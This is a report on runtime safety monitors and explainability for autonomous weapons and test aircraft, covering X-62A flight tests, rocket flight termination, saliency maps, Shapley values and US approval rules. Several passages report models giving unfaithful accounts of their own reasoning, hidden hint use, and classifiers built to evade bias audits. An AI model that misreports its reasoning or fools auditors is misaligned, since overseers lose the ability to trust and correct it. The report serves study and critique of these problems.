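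A good monitor has to check whether the fallback would succeed if it began now, because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. When the drone is 100 meters from the boundary and heading straight for it, it is still inside but can no longer turn in time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that is still at the permitted distance from its formation leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

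Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor called Guardrails around this check. Its fallback for an aircraft is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state x and finds how close the aircraft would come to any limit. In simplified notation,

H(x) = the smaller of e(T) and the minimum of h(t) for t from 0 to T

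Here h(t) is the distance to the nearest limit t seconds into the turn. The turn lasts at most T seconds, and e(T) is zero or more only if the aircraft has by then reached a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely. If H is zero or more, the whole turn is safe.

The proof follows from this definition. If the fallback takes full control by the time H reaches zero, a complete safe turn is still available, and the rest of the turn remains safe once it has begun. The proof holds whether the original commands came from a skilled pilot or a badly trained network.

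Guardrails does not switch abruptly. It mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × original + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βH)

With an illustrative β of 0.05 per meter, the fallback contributes less than 1 percent of the command when H is 100 meters, 37 percent at 20 meters, and all of it at zero. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that adjust commands slightly from those that switch to a planned maneuver. Some monitors of the second kind keep control until the vehicle meets stated conditions. Slight adjustments interfere less with the mission, but a planned maneuver is usually easier to analyze.

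Like proofs about neural networks that steer vehicles, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the vehicle is. Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a single point and leave out wind. If the drone's designers also ignored wind, a 10-meter-per-second wind blowing toward the boundary could carry the drone about 70 meters past it, even if the monitor acted on time.

### Flight tests on the X-62A

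The best-known flight evidence comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, installed learned programs, or agents, that could fly it. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The flights led to mock dogfights in September 2023 against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

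Aerospace America reported that engineers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already airborne. They could work that quickly because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the agents. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school did not change this system when it added machine learning. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that no test had carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

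The safety pilots could also disengage the agents themselves, but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the agents may still have reached the limits, because the trips work without pilot action. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in the early flights but some differences from simulation. Those differences are a good reason to verify a monitor separately from the training simulator.

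A weapon would have fewer protections than a test aircraft such as the X-62A. Hobbs and colleagues analyzed the hazards of a proposed X-62A test in which a neural network would fly in formation. They planned three layers of protection: a monitor that adjusts the network's commands, the safety trips, and the safety pilot. The trips confine experiments to part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The plan also allowed flights only by day and in good weather. A missile has no safety pilot, and its users may need its full performance in bad weather.

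Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft above an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and on the right side of a virtual fence. The g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

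These results support the method, but they are not strong statistical evidence. Even if the 14 tests had been independent, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent at 95 percent confidence. Guardrails also supervised a person in these flights, and the evidence for a learned controller comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor kept a neural network within collision and boundary limits on a detailed model of the X-62A.

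The agents have had harder tasks in later flights. The Aviationist (2026) reported tests of missile-evasion software, which pilots could again disengage. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

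In a parallel program that month, the school installed another company's agent and tested enhanced rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler does not report how often those rules intervened or whether they ever failed to. A safety reviewer would learn more from that information than from the number of successful intercepts.

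### Rockets that end their own flights

Space launch is a precedent with no pilot aboard to take over. Safety officers on the ground used to decide when to destroy a rocket that had strayed off course. Autonomous flight termination systems are now replacing those officers and their ground equipment, according to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024). Onboard software compares the rocket's position and speed with rules that people wrote before the launch, and it can end the flight without human approval. The rules are largely those the safety officers applied, and the software does not learn them from data.

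A common US design has two units, each with redundant sensor inputs. Either unit can end the flight, so a dangerous rocket can still be stopped if one fails. The launch company must also meet government requirements. The US Space Force governs those that protect the public, and NASA adds others for crewed missions and certifies each flight. Software accepted for satellite launches needs further examination before it can fly with people aboard.

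The same caution can destroy a healthy rocket. On March 5, 2026, the Japanese company Space One launched its third Kairos rocket, which destroyed itself 68.8 seconds later, 29 kilometers above the Pacific. The company had found no significant abnormality in the rocket's flight or equipment before that point, GMA News reported.

Mynavi News' *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) reports that the Kairos rocket had two safety channels and that its software was designed to end the flight if either failed, since a second failure would leave no way to stop the rocket. Static electricity probably put noise on a communication line in one channel, causing that channel's software to restart. The restart was a planned response, but the system ordered the rocket's destruction before communication returned. Space One's vice president, Nobuhiro Sekino, admitted that the company had not fully tested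 the timing. The company plans to remove static charge more thoroughly, make the equipment more resistant to noise, and change the software so that a restart does not end the flight.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two channels fails independently in 1 percent of flights. A rule that ends the flight when either channel fails would destroy about 2 percent of rockets for that reason alone. A rule that lets the rocket continue on one channel avoids those losses but leaves it with no working channel in 1 flight out of 10,000, which endangers people only if the rocket also strays. The stricter rule is easier to justify near a city than over an empty ocean.

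The first Kairos flight, in March 2024, lasted five seconds. *3rd time's the charm?* reports that the termination system ended it after detecting lower speed and thrust than expected. Mynavi News suggests that human controllers might have let the rocket continue, though nobody can know whether it would have reached orbit. A monitor can become a major cause of failure if its limits are too tight.

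### What a monitor cannot check in a weapon

A monitor is well suited to limits on place, time and motion, so it could enforce the rule in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end its attack or consult the operator.

A target's identity is much harder to check. A weapon homing on a bus inside the permitted area may have a normal position, speed and flight time, so the monitor would need its own way to recognize the bus. A second neural network would be as hard to verify as the first and might fail on the same images.

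An opponent could also try to deceive both. The National Academies report cites RobustBench, which tests how well networks classify images altered to fool them. The best accuracy on its well-established benchmark had not risen much above 70 percent.

A different kind of sensor can help, such as the receiver for aircraft identification signals in the interceptor example. Civilian trucks do not broadcast an equivalent signal, so commanders can instead confine the weapon to an area where they expect no civilian vehicles. The monitor can enforce the boundary, but the safety of any civilians inside it depends on how well people know the area.

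### When breaking off is not safe

Finding a safe fallback is also a problem. The National Academies report considers a self-driving vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer until it can see better. A missile usually cannot slow down to take another look. A missile flying at 250 meters per second covers the last 100 meters in 0.4 seconds, so a monitor with a half-second delay would act too late. Even with a faster monitor, a weapon that turns away may hit something else, and one that destroys itself drops debris on whatever is below.

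ASTM's standard defines a system's coverage as the situations in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can keep the vehicle safe. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within that coverage. The last moments of a missile's flight may lie outside it, because recovery is no longer possible. Designers of a weapon therefore need to calculate the last point at which it can break off safely, and ensure that the checks on its target are complete by then. The monitor cannot protect a person who walks into the target area after that point.

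Breaking off can be dangerous even when it is physically easy, because an interceptor that breaks off needlessly may let a drone through. The method Hobbs and colleagues used for their hazard analysis considers what would happen if each command came at the wrong time, lasted too long or too briefly, came when it wasn't needed, or did not come at all. Engineers should apply this method to the monitor's own command to break off, and the specification should limit both missed and needless interventions.

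### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A monitor could check only whether the scene resembles the training data, without identifying the target. Such monitors, called novelty detectors, usually compare the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of familiar objects. If they differ enough, the detector gives a warning, and the weapon can break off the attack or refer the decision to an operator.

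The National Academies report explains that such detectors miss cases because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. For example, if engine heat is enough to separate crewed aircraft from drones in the training images, the network may ignore most other features. The detector could then treat an electric light aircraft with a cool motor as an ordinary drone. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but developers cannot guarantee that the data include every way a new object might differ. A detector that uses learned image recognition to check for fog or darkness will also make mistakes.

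The report gives no general miss rate for these detectors. The rate depends on which unfamiliar objects the testers choose, so a single figure would be of limited use. For example, a detector might catch nearly every balloon but miss most electric aircraft.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A hypothetical detector catches 80 percent of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. If 10 of every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, it will catch 8, miss 2 and wrongly flag about 50 familiar ones, so only about one warning in seven will be correct. An operator with time to check each warning might accept that, but an interceptor that broke off at every warning would often let attackers through.

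The missed cases also increase the testing the classifier needs. With a safeguard that failed 1 percent of the time, the interceptor's classifier could err in up to 1 percent of encounters with crewed aircraft. If the only safeguard were a detector that missed 20 percent of the classifier's errors, that limit would fall to 0.05 percent. Testers would then need 5,990 independent encounters without a mistake, instead of 299, to show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier met the lower limit.

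## Explanations: who needs them and whether they can be trusted

An operator who is warned that a scene is unfamiliar still needs to know what is unfamiliar about it and whether the difference matters. Explainability rules are meant to give operators, engineers and others responsible for a weapon more information. The rules do not define what counts as an explanation, and some of the methods engineers use to produce one misrepresent the network.

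### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Department of Defense does not say who the relevant personnel are. Under this wording, people must be able to explain the technology and its data, but the weapon does not have to generate explanations, and nobody has to explain its individual decisions. A missile program could plausibly comply by keeping good records of its training data and employing engineers who can describe how the seeker works in general, even if none of them could say why it selected a particular truck.

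Other clauses require controls that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The armed forces must also train operators and commanders to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. For weapons that need senior approval, officials check that this training is adequate before the weapons are fielded.

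The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate a model's interpretability, which it defines as the degree to which people can interpret the model's decisions. That definition is nearly circular, but the manual's other requirements are more concrete. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react to it.

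Predicting a system outside its expected conditions is the hardest of these tasks. An interceptor crew may know how the weapon will respond to a drone in clear air but not in smoke. Testers could check this by showing crews recorded encounters, asking what the interceptor will do next, and comparing the answers with what the software does. If a crew were right 95 percent of the time in clear air and 55 percent of the time in smoke, the program would have to decide whether that was good enough, because neither the directive nor the manual specifies an explanation method or a passing score.

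Allied rules are similar. Under NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. NATO also applies the principle to AI-enabled autonomous systems. Britain calls its equivalent principle "Understanding". A 2022 policy requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways of achieving it. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* lists those individuals as developers, operators, decision-makers and other stakeholders, which is more specific than the American "relevant personnel".

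In the cover note to JSP 936, its directive on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. The ministry says teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. Negotiators at the UN arms talks removed the reference to explainability in September 2026.

A more definite rule is possible. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes a civil standard from the engineering body IEEE that defines measurable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders. At one level, for example, a user can ask the system why it has just done something. At a higher level, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A military customer could write such a level into a contract. An assessor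 would then check that the system can answer the question, but would need further tests to find out whether the answers are correct.

### Who needs to know what

The people responsible for a weapon have different questions about it, and they ask them at different times.

| Person | When | Typical question about the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development | Why does the classifier mistake gliders for drones? |
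| Tester | Before approval | What else might it mistake for the same reason? |
| Legal reviewer | Before the weapon is acquired | Can commanders use it lawfully in the intended conditions? |
| Commander | Before launch | Will it behave as expected here, with an evacuation flight due? |
| Investigator | After an accident | What in the scene did the software respond to? |

Existing explanation methods are most useful to designers. A Swedish Defence Research Agency report, quoted in the resource catalog We Count, found them useful mainly for identifying bugs. It called for more research into whether they also help users accurately understand the systems they operate. Testers can use the same methods to look for weaknesses, which was the purpose of the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 research requirement, *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems*.

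A short statement that the classifier is unreliable against gliders in haze would help a commander, who has little use for a picture of which pixels influenced the network. Testing can reveal this weakness without explaining its cause. An investigator does need to know why the system made a particular decision, but can spend weeks finding out.

Nobody can use an explanation during a missile's last seconds. A missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 kilometers in 10 seconds. If an operator needed those 10 seconds to study an explanation and decide whether to abort, the missile would have to send it from more than 2.5 kilometers away, and the scene could change before impact. A missile without a radio link could not send it at all. The philosopher Nathan Wood therefore concludes that explanations have "zero value" while a weapon operates without human oversight (Wood 2024, *Explainable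 AI in the military domain*).

Little is lost by generating explanations before or after a missile's flight instead of during it. A network with frozen weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so engineers can run explanation methods on a workstation, using test images before the flight or, afterward, any images the weapon transmitted. The missile's software does not need to include these methods. However, a crew that supervises a battery of interceptors and has half a minute to approve or stop a launch could use an explanation in that time, if it were accurate and quick to read.

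### Heat maps and Shapley values

Cima and colleagues note that "explainability" and "interpretability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings across fields. In practice, most explainability methods are designed to identify which parts of an input influenced the output.

For images, the usual result is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. In the simplest version, a program takes the network's score S for a category such as "drone" and calculates how much S would change if the brightness xᵢ of each pixel changed slightly:

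importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Pixels with large values appear bright on the map. Another version covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering a patch of cloud sharply lowers the score for "drone", but covering the aircraft barely changes it, the designer has found a serious fault.

A heat map shows which pixels were important, but not what the network computed from them. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other shows the evidence for "transverse flute". An operator who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, even though it supports the right answer no better than the other map supports an absurd one.

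Shapley values give each input a share of the credit for a score. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly. Imagine a classifier that uses only an object's speed and size. It gives a particular object a score of 0.9 for "drone". To find out what each measurement contributed, engineers replace one or both with values typical of airliners and run the classifier again:

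- neither measurement known: 0.2
- speed only: 0.5
- size only: 0.4
- both: 0.9

Adding speed raises the score by 0.3 if size is unknown and by 0.5 if size is known. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

speed: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.4

size: ½ × [(0.4 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. This makes the method attractive to auditors, because it accounts for the whole increase in the score.

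The Shapley values depend on the comparison, however. If engineers fill in the missing values from birds instead of airliners, the four scores might be 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for speed and 0.05 for size. Size matters much less because birds and small drones are about equally big. Both calculations are correct, but one compares the object with airliners and the other with birds, so a report that gives only one of them can mislead. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so for images engineers group pixels and estimate the values from a sample.

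### Simpler models in place of the network

Engineers can also explain a network with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced LIME, a method that does this for one input at a time. It hides different parts of an image, records how the network's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested its explanation method, LIME, on a deliberately flawed classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, ten trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, but only three still did after seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that explanations can help trained people find a fault, although this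 fault was simple and the method displayed it clearly.

A surrogate can also imitate a network's behavior as a whole. Suppose a short decision tree agrees with the interceptor's classifier in 97 percent of encounters, and the classifier is allowed to err in only 1 percent of encounters with crewed aircraft. All of those errors could be among the 3 percent of encounters where the two disagree, so engineers who studied the tree might learn nothing about them.

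Engineers can avoid that problem by installing the simple model instead of the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains decision trees to imitate learned controllers, then proves properties of the trees themselves, including the stability of one that balances a pole on a moving cart. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues more generally that developers should start with models that people can read.

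Her advice suits a component that receives a few meaningful numbers, such as speeds and angles. It is harder to follow for a seeker, whose input is pixels. Some designers compromise by using a network to detect parts, such as wheels or a turret, and a human-written rule to combine the detections. Reviewers can read the rule, but they still have to test the network.

Engineers have also used these methods outside image recognition, on learned flight controllers. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Path Planning*, He, Aouf and Song (2021) trained a network in simulation to fly a small quadrotor through unfamiliar surroundings. They attributed its commands to its inputs and produced short texts and pictures explaining to users what had triggered a particular maneuver, along with an analysis of the network's overall behavior that experts could use to evaluate and improve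 it. The work does not establish that users who read the texts would be better at predicting what the quadrotor will do.

### Studying a network's internal workings

A more ambitious approach is to work out what each unit in the network computes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for parts of an image-recognition network. It describes a unit that responds to cars, which receives signals from units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights favor windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A weapon reviewer would like a similar account of how a seeker recognizes targets.

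In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as many unrelated concepts packed into a single neuron. So a label such as "truck detector" may be wrong for the images that matter, even if it fits the unit's behavior on most images.

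Most recent work of this kind concerns language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the approximate size of the answer while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it gave a fluent but wrong explanation, describing the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

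Researchers have since lowered their aims. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how another team turned to practical tasks on which it could test its methods. Anthropic's team made a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will focus on safety work that produces results within 18 months. The team has had more success converting a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on that work. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main protection against a misbehaving model.

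This is probably the best-equipped group in the field, so a missile program should not promise a complete explanation of its seeker. A seeker's network is much smaller than a language model, which makes it easier to study. But it performs a task that people cannot describe well in words, and far fewer researchers can access it.

### Testing explanations against the network

An explanation can look sensible yet have little to do with how the network works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A network with random weights cannot recognize anything, so a heat map that depends on what the network learned should change completely. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared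 the maps with those of normally trained networks.

Simple gradient maps and a popular method called Grad-CAM passed the test. Two others, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same picture after the researchers had randomized the network's upper layers. These two methods mostly traced the edges of objects, which an edge-detection program can do without ever being trained on those objects. People found the pictures convincing because a sharp outline of a truck looks like proof that the network has recognized a truck.

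A map can pass the checks and still be wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative maps can score highly on them. The checks are useful for rejecting methods but a poor way to choose the best one.

Faithfulness tests check whether the pixels that a map marks as important really affect the result. One such test deletes those pixels and measures whether accuracy falls, but accuracy may fall only because an image with holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) therefore deleted the pixels from the training images as well and trained a new network each time. If the deleted pixels were the important ones, even the new network should do badly.

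Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. With 90 percent of the pixels deleted at random, a retrained network still classified about 64 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77 percent for the original network. One weakness of the test is that a retrained network may use pixels that the original did not. The test therefore measures where the useful information is, which is not quite the same as what the original network relied on.

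A developer could also produce misleading explanations on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race but appeared unbiased under LIME and SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values. Both methods feed a model altered inputs. The classifiers detected these inputs, which look slightly unnatural, and did not use race to classify them. A contractor has an incentive to make a seeker look reasonable, so government testers should choose the explanation methods and run them on the installed software themselves.

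Explanations may also become less accurate when people need them most. According to an article in War on the Rocks, explanations of object detection often degrade when the data shift. A heat map that is accurate only in clear air would not help a crew predict what the weapon will do in smoke.

Written explanations have the same problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that write out their reasoning by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on a written rationale for a proposed target.

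### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even an accurate explanation is useful to an operator only if it leads to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this by having 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants saw how it worked.

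In this experiment, people who saw a simple model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The manual lists predicting a system and recognizing its unexpected behavior as separate things to evaluate. Testers need to measure both, because a design that improves one may harm the other.

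Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and improved their results no more than displaying the AI's confidence did. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 308 participants, found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they also received sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

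An invented example shows how a test could miss this danger. The interceptor's software marks 1,000 objects as hostile, but 50 of them are harmless. Without explanations, the crew approves 855 of the 950 correct marks and 25 of the 50 wrong ones. With explanations, it approves 912 correct marks and 40 wrong ones. The crew's share of right decisions rises from 88 percent to about 92 percent, and crew members would probably report more trust in the system if surveyed. Yet the crew also approves launches at 15 more harmless objects. The manual tells testers to evaluate "confidence between the user and the DoD system", but they should be careful not to count more confidence as an improvement in itself.

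*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. For an interceptor crew, a display reading "marked hostile, no identification signal, last seen on an airliner route" would be quick to check, whereas a heat map would require the crew to judge the infrared image again.

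In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) got a similar improvement by making people think before they accepted the AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. This reduced overreliance among their 199 participants more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A crew under missile attack may also have no time for the extra step.

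*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Combinations did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

Nearly all of these participants were civilians doing low-stakes tasks without much time pressure. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied a task closer to weapons use, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short familiarization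 course could make overreliance worse. Testers can only find out by running such experiments with trained crews, including cases in which the system is wrong.

Those experiments are becoming more urgent. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person monitoring such a system has to notice an error and step in, which is harder than deciding whether to start an action. The doctrine cites the risk of relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

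### Whether a tested weapon needs explaining

Wood accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters, but doubts that they make the use of a weapon more responsible. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that soldiers use them responsibly because they can predict when the weapons will work and when they won't. A soldier can avoid using a weapon in conditions where it fails without knowing why it fails.

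Wood compares an AI weapon to a military dog. A handler cannot read the dog's mind, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general much better and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood wants AI weapons to have dedicated handlers too. He worries that an explanation feature could become a "check box" for approval, and that commanders would then hand the weapon to people with too little training on that system.

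Wood also cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system was not a machine-learned black box, and Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, the machine and other units. But the case can also support the argument for explanations, because a clearer account of what the system had measured might have helped. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, and the display did not make the trend easy to see. The directive's rules on controls and feedback are meant to address this problem.

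The dog comparison is weaker for missiles than for a system that a crew uses every day. A handler works with one dog for years, but a missile flies only once, and its crew may never have fired one before. Developers can also retrain the missile's network from one month to the next, so any experience the crew has may be with an older version. Simulators could give crews some of the familiarity that Wood wants, provided they run the current software and reproduce its mistakes.

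Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their weapons cautiously, accepting missed targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones. A base under drone attack has a strong reason to risk wrong targets rather than miss a drone, as the crew in the interceptor example did when it lowered its threshold.

The strongest objection to relying on tests alone is that a system might pass them for reasons that have nothing to do with the target, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, raises this objection in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). Suppose every truck in a seeker's training and test images had left tracks in snow, and the network had learned to look for the tracks. It could pass 299 independent encounters and then home in on a bus that had driven through snow. More tests of the same kind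 would not reveal the fault, but a heat map might.

Once engineers suspect that the network relies on the tracks, they can collect images of trucks without tracks and tracks without trucks, and measure the effect. The explanation does not have to be fully trustworthy, because the new test will confirm or refute it. Wood could accept this use, since it happens before deployment. But an explanation should not replace testing, because a map that highlights the truck and not the tracks is weak evidence that the network is sound.

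Lawyers also want explanations. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* points out that, under the law of war, the legality of an action often depends on whether the explanation for it is true. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, and may have to justify those judgments later. An article in the Australian defense journal The Forge raises a similar concern about accountability within the armed forces, arguing that commanders cannot meet their doctrine's standard of justification if they cannot explain an AI system's conclusion.

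This shows that commanders need reasons for their own decisions, which differ from an account of the network's weights. A commander could say, "I sent the weapon into that area because aerial surveillance showed no civilian vehicles there, and tests showed that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 buses for trucks in clear weather." The surveillance and test results justify the decision, unless the weapon was used in haze or the tests did not cover that type of bus. A commander who only approves targets proposed by software is less able to justify an attack, because the reasons for choosing those targets are largely in the software.

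Boothby also argues that a person who makes a mistake can usually say what went wrong, and others can learn from it, while the cause of a network's error may never be found. He is right about the network, but people's accounts of their own errors are often unreliable too. Engineers can at least rerun a network thousands of times on the same image with small changes, which isn't possible with a human gunner.

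*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats prediction and understanding as connected but separate. It starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. One example is a drone that maps unknown tunnels. It may be very reliable, yet nobody can say in advance exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that what matters is whether people can predict the response to a given situation. That is fair, but a network's response can change because of details that people do not notice, such as slight blur, so an operator may not realize that the situation is new.

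Neither side has a threshold. Boothby suggests that governments set required levels of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, with the highest for decisions about nuclear weapons, but he leaves open how testers would measure them. When UNIDIR published Holland Michel's study, its *Mystery Machines* (2020) also pointed out that it was unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" mean. For operators, at least, a program could begin with the prediction test that the manual implies. It could require crews to predict the weapon's response correctly in a stated share of encounters, with separate figures for unfamiliar conditions and for how often crews stop the weapon when it is wrong. This would not require settling which explanation method is best, and crews that met the figures using a good handbook and many hours in a simulator would not need heat maps.

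## Approval, legal review and changes after fielding

Officials must still accept the test results, proofs and crew scores that a program has collected. In the United States, unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before it enters development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Lawyers review all of these weapons, including the exempt ones.

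### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires a first approval before formal development, when engineering of a product begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The second approval comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially a prototype. Sending a few hundred experimental drones to a war zone would therefore still require the second approval.

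The officials check designs and plans the first time, and mostly results the second time.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The program has demonstrated that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on time and area | The design keeps to them, or breaks off or consults the operator | No separate check |
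| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safety and security features are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
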